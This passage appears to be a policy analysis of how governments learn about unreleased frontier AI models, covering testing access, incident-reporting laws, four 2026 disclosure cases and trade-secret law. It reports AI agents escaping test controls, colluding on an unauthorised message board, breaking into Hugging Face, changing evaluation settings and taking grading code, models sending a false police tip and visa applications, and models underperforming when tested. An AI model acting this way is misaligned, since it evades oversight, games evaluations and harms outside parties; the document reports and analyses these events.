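In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Stan. The stated reason was to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to the Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official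 told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had made available only to a group of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to AISI.

The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to a Reuters story published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. AISI had lost and regained access within weeks, without any British law or decision playing a part. During those weeks the British government, which had by far the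 better-funded institute, could have known less about the newest American models than a dozen private firms did.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control. The first is internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team then checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people.

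The reports go to the board, and none of the Accord's reported terms commits a company to disclose anything to the government. The Accord creates no new legal requirements, although President Trump called it "morally binding", and the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Ten days later, the president's AI task force told developers to report security incidents involving their models, a duty the Accord had left out.

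The Accord could still produce useful records. If Lab A signed it and complied, the company would monitor its model's capabilities from training onwards, whether or not it ever sold the model, and an outside auditor would assess that monitoring. The hidden model would then be documented, and someone outside Lab A would know about it. The Accord gives officials no right to see the records or question the auditor, but it acknowledges that future laws might make its terms legally binding.

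### What a test measures

Government testers choose subjects that worry governments, mainly cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their tests may therefore reveal a lead in either area but miss one in designing computer chips or predicting markets. The two institutes' 2024 tests also covered software and AI development, where a lead is more likely to grow. Executive Order 14409 does not require the NSA to test for that kind of lead.

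Testers cannot tell from a high score which method produced it. They can ask the company, and the Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the federal programme may face more probing questions about architecture and training data. But testing the model would not confirm most of the company's answers.

The score can also be too low. Testers have to draw out a model's abilities by writing good instructions, providing suitable tools and allowing enough time, and the company's own engineers have had months of practice. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of hacking problem in one attempt out of five. A tester who allows one attempt per problem will record a success rate of 20%. If Lab A allows ten independent attempts and has software that recognises a correct answer, its success rate is

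1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

Both figures are for the same model. The larger one better reflects what Lab A can do with it, because the company can afford to run the extra attempts.

A model may also behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested. It might be more cautious than in ordinary use, or perform below its ability. More tests of the same kind would not fix this, because the model could recognise those too. A good score is therefore strong evidence that a model has an ability, provided the answers were not in its training data, but a poor score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

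Small tests have a further limit when officials want to compare companies. On the relation between compute and test scores described earlier, Lab A's fourfold efficiency would raise a score of 50% to about 62%. Suppose it had the same effect on a hacking test with 40 tasks. Treating the two models' results as independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be

√[(0.62 × 0.38 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ 40] ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

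The expected gap of 12 points is barely larger than this, so chance could easily hide Lab A's lead or make it look twice as large. A tester would need about 130 tasks for a gap of that size to exceed the usual 95% margin of error. Giving both models the same tasks and comparing them task by task would help.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. AISI saw unauthorised actions in about 8% of its 122 runs. If every run carried the same independent risk, a tester who did only ten runs would have had a 43% chance of seeing no unauthorised actions.

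### Lab A's model inside and outside the laboratory

Suppose Lab A decides to sell its model and first lends a government tester a version with reduced safeguards. The tester also has Lab B's latest model. In a second case, Lab A keeps its model in-house and never mentions it, while the tester continues to receive the models Lab A sells. The answers to the six questions differ greatly between the two cases.

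| Question | The tester receives Lab A's model | Lab A never offers it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model exist? | Yes | The tester does not know |
| How capable is it? | A good estimate in the fields tested, probably too low | Unknown |
| Which method produced it? | Unknown, unless Lab A explains | Unknown |
| Is it soon enough? | Under the federal framework, at most 30 days before release to partners | No |
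| How does it compare with rivals' models? | Clear if Lab B's model takes the same tests and the gap is large | The tester compares Lab A's older products and may rank the company too low |
| Can anyone check the evidence? | Yes, by repeating the tests, but not that this is Lab A's best model | There is no evidence to check |

Direct testing is most useful for comparing models, because a tester can give every model the same tasks under the same conditions. CAISI has had agreements with five leading American companies and can download open-weight models from China, so it is better placed to rank developers than the officials in Brussels or Sacramento who receive safety documents.

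Testing can mislead officials when Lab A withholds its best model. Suppose the model Lab A sells scores 47%, Lab B's scores 50% and Lab A's hidden model would score 62%. A careful tester would report that Lab A was slightly behind, and would have sound data to support it. Officials who read the report might be more confident in the wrong ranking than they would have been without a test. They could reduce this risk by asking each company to confirm in writing that it had no stronger model, though neither the order nor NIST's announcement mentions such a statement.

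Even a successful test can come too late. If Lab A used its model in-house for nine months before releasing it to partners, and gave the government access for the last 30 days, testers would first see the model after about eight months. Lab B might need four to fifteen months to catch up, so by then more than half of Lab A's lead would be over, and possibly all of it.

### How far governments can rely on voluntary access

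Voluntary testing can change as fast as the models do. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference in August that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours, and argued for a flexible arrangement in which companies and the government exchange information. The 48-hour figure is an exaggeration, but the worry is reasonable. A test of hacking skill can become too easy within months, and testers working under voluntary agreements can replace it without waiting for a legislature.

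Trust is another advantage. A company that expects help in finding its model's weaknesses has a reason to lend testers a version without safeguards. If the results could lead to a fine, its lawyers might insist on handing over only what the law required. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google have also volunteered information that testers had not requested, telling the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption.

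The NSA also has expertise that most regulators lack. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and defence, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. Other agencies in the programme are less prepared. CISA has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school.

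But companies can choose which models to submit, so voluntary testing is likely to miss the ones that matter most for a hidden lead. A company has good reason to submit a model it is about to sell, since problems found early are cheaper to fix, but much less reason to submit one it is using to get ahead of its rivals, especially if other agencies might see the results. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short.

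Governments can also redirect or silence testers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new director four days into the job in April 2026, and that in May the Commerce Department deleted the web page about its newest testing agreements without explanation. The halt to publication followed in June. CAISI may still know which company is ahead, but Congress, allied governments and the public can no longer learn this from its reports.

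A legal duty to list unreleased models would fix the worst of these weaknesses without replacing voluntary testing. If officials knew that Lab A's model existed, they could ask for it by name, and they would learn something even if the lab refused.

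## How hidden capabilities came to light in 2026

Government testers can only examine the models that companies hand over. In 2026, officials learned about several unreleased capabilities in other ways, sometimes because a model did something its developer didn't intend.

Companies file incident reports when a model causes harm or comes close to it, and these unplanned disclosures may reveal that the model exists and what it can do. Suppose Lab A's internal model broke into another company's network. Officials who had never heard of the model would learn from the report that Lab A had it and that it could hack, but probably not how Lab A chose the training data.

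### When a company must report an incident

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which the statute limits to four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results.
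4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth kind can occur without any actual harm, so it is the likeliest to expose an internal model early.

Under the reporting rules, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, a report has four parts: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. California could learn from the last part that a company is using a model the state did not know about, but the report does not cover how capable the model is or how the company trained it.

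| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The four kinds of event above | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES; for imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Largely as in California | 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
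| EU Code of Practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The EU's definition is the broadest, because a serious cyberattack counts even if nobody is injured. Signatories of the Code must also follow up their first report with an analysis of the cause, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. Officials would then know more about what the model did, but still not about how the company trained it.

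All of these deadlines start when the company discovers the incident. A company that does not check its records therefore never faces a deadline, and one that checks them late can still report on time. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that one of its models had broken into a real system in January. If that had been a reportable incident in California, the 15-day reporting period would have started in August.

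SB 53 also lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A company can then comply with the federal standard instead, and that standard does not have to include reporting to California. If the federal government created a qualifying system, California could stop receiving reports.

In September 2026 no such federal system existed. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports no broad American duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour or alarming new capabilities that had not yet caused concrete harm. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state has a law on leaks of personal data. But these rules may not apply when a company sees something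 alarming in a test.

### The Super Intelligence Force's directive

On 9 October 2026 the White House tried to fill this gap with a public statement from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had formed at the end of September under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this is "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full text in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

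The directive is much broader than the state laws because it applies to all AI companies, with no compute threshold or revenue test. It would cover Lab A's original model, which SB 53 would not. However, it doesn't define "incident", so Lab A could decide for itself whether an odd test result was one.

The statement's legal force is doubtful. It cites no statute and, as Curi and colleagues point out, does not make clear what would happen to a company that stayed silent. It refers to the administration's agreement with the leading companies, the White House Accord, which is nonbinding. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting six days later and discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, was to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and similar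 problems.

A company might answer officials even if they lack a clear power to make it do so, because the government has other ways to put pressure on it. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) helps lead the task force, and the FTC had raised the threat of legal action over product safety days after the companies signed the Accord. The government had also already stopped Anthropic from releasing models to foreign nationals.

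The task force changed its approach in November. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that at a White House meeting on 12 November, task force officials urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months and possibly longer. They argued that the old standards for regulatory action discouraged companies from sharing important information. This is plausible, since a company that expects punishment will interpret "incident" narrowly. But this was only a recommendation to agencies, and it does not protect companies from states or private claimants. Four days after the meeting, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times.

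In addition to asking for reports, the task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in early April 2026 but withheld it from the general public, mainly because of its hacking ability. The company gave it to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

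Anthropic polled its staff in March about the model's effect on their output, so the model was already speeding up AI research before the announcement. The poll does not show when researchers began using the model.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that the company had briefed the Trump administration on its unreleased Mythos model, even as it was suing the Department of Defense (*Anthropic Confirms Briefing Trump Administration on Unreleased, "Dangerous" Mythos AI Model*). Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) relayed a Politico story, which Reuters could not immediately confirm, that CAISI was testing the model's hacking skill by mid-April despite a presidential ban on working with the company. Staff of at least three congressional committees had held or requested briefings.

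Other officials waited longer. CISA, which helps defend American networks, received full access only in about the second week of June, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use on 9 June. The agency with the most obvious defensive need for Mythos Preview therefore got full access at about the time ordinary customers could buy a similar model.

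The government learned about Mythos Preview through a voluntary briefing, and the public through an announcement. California's SB 53 may have played a small part. If the model's training exceeded the law's threshold, giving the model to outside organisations counted as deployment and required a transparency report, but only once they received the model. An internal-use summary might have mentioned the model earlier, but California keeps those summaries confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether one did.

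The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The earlier trend implied that a model this good at exploiting flaws would appear in about November, so an official relying on it in March would have badly underestimated what one company already had.

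A model seven months ahead of trend may not be seven months ahead of rivals, because another company could have had an equally good model that it had not announced. Epoch AI could not have included such a model. The estimate also does not show where the jump came from.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their controls, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs. The model with the broadest confirmed role in the incident was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Outsiders don't know how long OpenAI had been using it.

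METR published its investigation in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than steal the answers.

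These findings revealed an ability that an ordinary test might have missed, because testing one copy of a model on one task at a time does not show what hundreds of copies can do together. Lab A's model might look only slightly better than Lab B's on such a test but be much more useful when many copies work as a team. The findings also came from an outside organisation, which makes them better evidence than a company's own account.

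OpenAI announced the break-in and informed the EU's AI Office. A legal duty more plausibly helped prompt disclosure here than in the other three cases. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, although it could dispute whether the AI Act covers a model used only in-house.

California's law is harder to apply. The break-in caused no reported injuries or catastrophic damage, so only the fourth kind of incident is likely to fit. Agents that secretly exchanged messages might have been deceiving their developer to get around its controls. OpenAI could argue that this happened during an evaluation, but that defense may not hold because the evaluation was designed to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The state would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Incident reports are exempt from California's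 public records act, so the public cannot look up whether OpenAI filed one.

The break-in itself did more to expose hidden capabilities than any of these rules, because it affected another company, Hugging Face, which had its own reasons to investigate and talk about it. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, Hugging Face would have had nothing to notice. Some of them also attacked OpenAI itself, but only its staff were in a position to discover that. According to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (2026), on 19 July five agents changed evaluation settings on the company's research computers and retrieved private grading code.

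The case showed that an unreleased model existed and roughly how capable it was, but not how OpenAI had trained it or how it compared with rivals' internal models.

### The visa applications

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its "testing models" had submitted visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Curi and colleagues cite a department official who said that staff processed none of the applications and that the model did not compromise any systems.

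Nobody has publicly identified the model, so it is unclear whether it had been released. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, at least four months after the first application, and then took one to three weeks to tell the department. It contacted the Super Intelligence Force the next day, which responded with its directive.

The same day, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several other cases. In some, Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server. In others, it worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic wrote that it had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

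One of the agencies, the Philadelphia police department, made its case public. Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the department an invented tip, dated 18 July, about an unsolved murder, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. The department had the tip for more than two months without knowing that an AI model had written it. It later called the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip unacceptable.

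Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's product lines, and customers could already buy this version. The tip shows that a serious-sounding incident need not involve an advanced model. Filling in an online form takes little skill, and the problem was that the model used a real one. If an official ranked companies by their incidents, the ranking would partly reflect how carefully each company set up its tests.

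Anthropic's disclosure appears to have been voluntary under the published rules. No one was hurt, and nothing suggests a higher catastrophic risk, so SB 53 probably did not apply. Of the four cases, this one had the most effect on policy because it prompted the federal directive, but it revealed the least about any lead.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

The last case came to light without any model misbehaving. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026).

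The companies say only that they made the discoveries in "recent months" and are deliberately withholding the exact timelines. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, promptly by their own account, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) reported that the NSA cited discoveries AI companies had disclosed to it privately.

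Britain learned of the discovery from the United States. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the finding was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). A mathematical result is unusually good evidence of what a model can do, because an expert can check a weakness in an algorithm without seeing the model that found it. A government can therefore confirm at least part of the model's capabilities from its output alone.

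For three days, the partial disclosure could have led even careful outside readers to attribute the government's alarm to the wrong discovery. On 30 November, Anthropic had announced a different result, in which unreleased models found a theoretical attack on two of the new post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. The NSA issued its warning two days after Anthropic's announcement, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connected the warning with that research. The connection was reasonable, but the joint statement explains that the newly disclosed weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's earlier papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards.

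Only this case, of the four, allows a comparison between companies. If both found such weaknesses independently, neither is far ahead of the other in this kind of mathematics, or at least neither stayed far ahead for long. The statement gives no dates, so one company could have been months earlier. It also omits which algorithms are affected, which models found the weaknesses and how.

Withholding those details is reasonable because an attacker could use them. But the case also shows that a company that volunteers information may risk being asked to pause its research, a request it would not receive if it kept quiet about the discovery. In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, according to a summary on the news site Digg.

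### Law, briefings and announcements

| Case | How the government learned | Part played by a legal duty | Was the training method revealed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Voluntary briefing, around the time of the public announcement | Possibly a report to California | No |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Public announcement and a notice to the AI Office | Possibly the EU's duty to report incidents | No |
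| Visa applications | Voluntary notice | None that is apparent | No |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | Voluntary private disclosure | None that is apparent | No |

These capabilities came to light mainly through voluntary disclosure, partly because other people had to act on the information. Software companies had to fix flaws, government agencies had to check their records, and everyone who relied on the affected cryptography had to replace it. In each case, staying silent could have exposed outsiders to harm and the company to blame.

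The motives that brought these four cases to light give little reason to expect companies to volunteer their training techniques. If Lab A told the government that it could train models four times as efficiently, there would be no flaw to fix, and Lab A would risk losing its advantage if the information spread.

### The selection problem

The known cases are those that someone reported or that caused visible damage. They are a poor sample of all hidden leads, because a lead that causes no trouble is much less likely to become known.

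Three of the four cases clearly involved unreleased models. Suppose every such lead has the same chance, q, of becoming public within the year. The total number of leads is then roughly

N ≈ 3 ÷ q.

If outsiders found 75% of the leads, there were about four, and they missed one. If they found 10%, there were about thirty, and they missed 27. The three known cases fit both figures equally well, so they can't be used to estimate the share that outsiders found.

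A second search can sometimes help estimate how much the first one missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching another sample. If most fish in the second catch already have marks, the first catch probably included most of the fish in the lake. To estimate the total, biologists multiply the number of fish in the first catch by the number in the second, then divide by the number of marked fish in the second.

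In July, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that an internal research model was among those responsible, so the scan also brought an unreleased model to public attention. But the scan had missed some transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found them in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

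Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The fish formula gives 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which suggests that Anthropic had found them all. The estimate assumes that the two searches were independent, but both relied on AI models that might overlook the same things. Anthropic discovered the visa applications only in late September, though it considers such cases much less severe.

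A company can repeat a search of its own transcripts, but nobody has a complete list of hidden leads across companies, let alone two independent lists. A compulsory register of unreleased models could provide the first list, and whistleblower reports could provide part of a second.

The known cases are also skewed toward hacking, cryptography and misused websites, where an outsider may suffer harm or need a warning. If a model were exceptionally good at planning training runs, there would be no victim to report it. All four cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which may hold most of the unreleased capabilities or may disclose more than other companies do.

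Lab A's model would probably not appear in such a sample. It chooses training data and designs experiments inside one company, and the better Lab A controls it, the less likely it is to cause an incident. If companies generally became better at controlling their models, they would have fewer incidents to report, and officials would learn less about what the models could do.

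## Trade secrets and who may see what is disclosed

Officials will learn of a lead that causes no incidents, such as Lab A's, only if the company tells them. The company's strongest legal reason for not telling them is that its methods are trade secrets. California and the EU therefore have rules on what a company may withhold and who may read what it discloses.

### Why a training technique is a trade secret

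A trade secret is information that a company keeps secret and that is valuable because competitors don't have it. The owner loses legal protection if the information becomes generally known, or if the owner reveals it to someone with no duty to keep it confidential. The owner can sue someone who steals the information, but not a rival who discovers it independently. A patent, by contrast, gives the inventor a temporary monopoly on an invention in exchange for publishing it.

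Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, shows that many things inside an AI company could qualify as trade secrets, including its model architecture, its research ideas and its knowledge of what doesn't work. Even the fact that a company has reached a certain capability may qualify. Lab A could therefore claim secrecy for the existence of its in-house model as well as for how it chooses training data.

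Hattingh (2026) writes in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that trade secret claims are easier to establish for specific instructions than for general descriptions, because a competitor can copy the instructions. Lab A's rule for scoring passages is a strong example, since a rival could try it in its next training run and a customer can't work it out from the finished model. To match Lab A's model without the rule, Lab B would have to run the same cluster of 11,700 chips for 300 more days, or about 84 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the rule saves about $170 million on one run.

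It is difficult to win a lawsuit after a trade secret gets out. xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of obtaining xAI's secrets through former xAI employees. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. A company that doubts it could win such a case has more reason to keep its methods secret, even from regulators.

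### What California lets companies black out

Under SB 53, a company may redact the documents it has to publish, such as its safety framework, where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

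Suppose Lab A's model is large enough for SB 53 to apply, and its framework commits it to reassessing risks after any big gain in training efficiency. The framework's draft gives the data-selection technique and its fourfold gain as an example. Lab A could black out the example and write, "We have removed a description of a training method that competitors could copy." Readers would learn that Lab A has a method it wants to hide, but not what the method does or how much it saves. If Lab A thought even this revealed too much, it could describe the removed text only as "technical information."

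No clause in SB 53 lets officials ask for the unredacted text or contest a redaction. Hattingh found in September 2025 that the draft bills in New York, Illinois and Michigan let officials ask for it. California's attorney general could presumably seek the text as evidence in a lawsuit, and the five-year rule ensures that it still exists. But Lab B might have caught up by the time a case got that far.

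Hattingh proposes two changes. A company could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk. It would also have to send its redactions and the reasons for them to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the company's side. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already allow such challenges. These changes would reveal more about a model's dangers but not much more about a company's lead over its rivals, because the public can usually understand a model's risks without knowing that its training cost a quarter as much as a rival's.

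Martinez (2025) points out that the right to redact covers only published documents. Lab A therefore could not black out lines in the internal-use summary it sends to Cal OES. Martinez also notes that developers often license other firms' confidential information under non-disclosure agreements, which may conflict with a duty to report. Lab A can probably avoid both problems by leaving the technique out of the summary, since the law doesn't specify what a summary must contain.

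In SB 53, the California Legislature exempted internal-use summaries, incident reports and employees' reports from public-records requests, reasoning that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the attorney general may share incident and employee reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The law doesn't list foreign governments as recipients. State lawmakers and the federal government could therefore receive an employee's warning about Lab A's model, but SB 53 doesn't provide the same route for the company's own summary.

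### Article 78 in the EU

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* governs how officials treat a company's information and gives the company no general right to withhold it. The Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, including source code, except in cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, such as journalism and whistleblowing in the public interest. Officials may request only the data strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers, and they must store it securely and delete it as soon as they no longer need it.

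Margoni and King (2026) describe the Act's duties for general-purpose models as a tiered system of transparency. Oliver and Bommasani state that everyone who receives information from the Model Documentation Form, including the companies that build on the model, must keep it confidential. But an engineer at such a company who reads how Lab A filters its data can keep that information confidential and still be influenced by it.

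The duty to delete information may make it harder to detect one company's lead over another. An official needs both companies' figures to calculate that Lab A is four times as efficient as Lab B. If the AI Office requested Lab A's form in March and deleted it in June, it would have to request the form again when Lab B's arrived in September, and give a legal reason. The rule leaves less for a thief to steal, but makes it harder to follow a company's progress over several years.

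Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours secrecy, because the Act doesn't define "strictly necessary" and companies can claim trade secrecy with little proof. This objection is weaker when officials suspect a danger, because assessing risk is one of the purposes listed in Article 78.

The Commission and EU governments may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Britain's AISI might not qualify even with an agreement, because it tests models but doesn't regulate companies.

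| Reader | Redacted lines in a California framework | California internal-use summary | EU technical documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising agency | No right to them in SB 53 | Cal OES staff with a need to know | AI Office, on request |
| Other domestic authorities | No route in SB 53 | No route in SB 53 | National authorities, through the AI Office |
| Legislature | No route in SB 53 | No route in SB 53 | No route in Article 78 |
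| Foreign authorities | No route in SB 53 | No route in SB 53 | Regulators with a confidentiality agreement |
| Public and rivals | A description of what is missing | Nothing | Nothing, though companies that build on the model receive part |

### Monsanto and the takings argument

An American law requiring companies to disclose their methods would face two main constitutional objections: that it takes their property and that it forces them to speak.

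The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The leading case on trade secrets is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. Congress later let the agency publish much of this data and use it to judge competitors' applications. The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each item:

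- Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide law was silent about secrecy. A general criminal law punished officials for unauthorised leaks, but that was not a promise to Monsanto, so there was no taking.
- From then until 30 September 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed that the EPA would not publish it or use it for rivals. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- From 1 October 1978, the law told companies in advance how the EPA might use and publish their data. Monsanto chose to submit data in return for the right to sell its products, so there was no taking.

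The Court did not block the law even for the data covered by the promise, because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards.

On this reasoning, a state could probably require companies to disclose their methods as a condition of selling future models, as long as it warned them in advance and had a legitimate reason. A confidential filing would be safer still, because Monsanto's secrets would have lost their value through others being able to read or use them, and a regulator who keeps a secret doesn't cause that loss.

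Requiring Lab A to publish the technique behind a model it never sells would be harder to justify. Monsanto received a registration in exchange for its data, but Lab A needs no permission to use its own model, so it would get nothing in return. A law that applied to techniques developed under an earlier promise of secrecy would also be open to legal challenge.

Promises of secrecy made now could limit later disclosure laws. Hattingh warns that unqualified redaction rights may lead companies to expect permanent secrecy. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products where this could reduce risks to public health. Nobody had explicitly promised Philip Morris secrecy, but the court inferred a reasonable expectation of it from the long legal tradition of allowing companies to keep such secrets.

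### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish high-level summaries of their training data. The summaries cover twelve topics, including the data's sources and size, how the developer cleaned it, and whether any of it is synthetic. The law has no exemption for trade secrets. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law gave competitors "a roadmap" to how xAI trains its models.

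On 4 March 2026 federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found xAI's takings claim, as pleaded, unlikely to succeed. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he also criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals". Hattingh had expected this difficulty. A company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how, so it is hard to show that a high-level summary would destroy the secret.

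The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the judge's reasoning at length. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. California therefore has to show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and is not more extensive than necessary. The judge saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this test, but did not think xAI had shown it was likely to win.

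On 18 November xAI asked the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court to reverse the decision. The court had not published a ruling by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). In a brief described in *xAI v. Bonta* (Knight Institute, 2026), the Knight Institute argues that developers control what the public knows about systems that are becoming part of daily life. The Open Markets Institute, which also supports California, warns that AI would become much harder to govern if companies could use the First Amendment to hide basic facts about their products.

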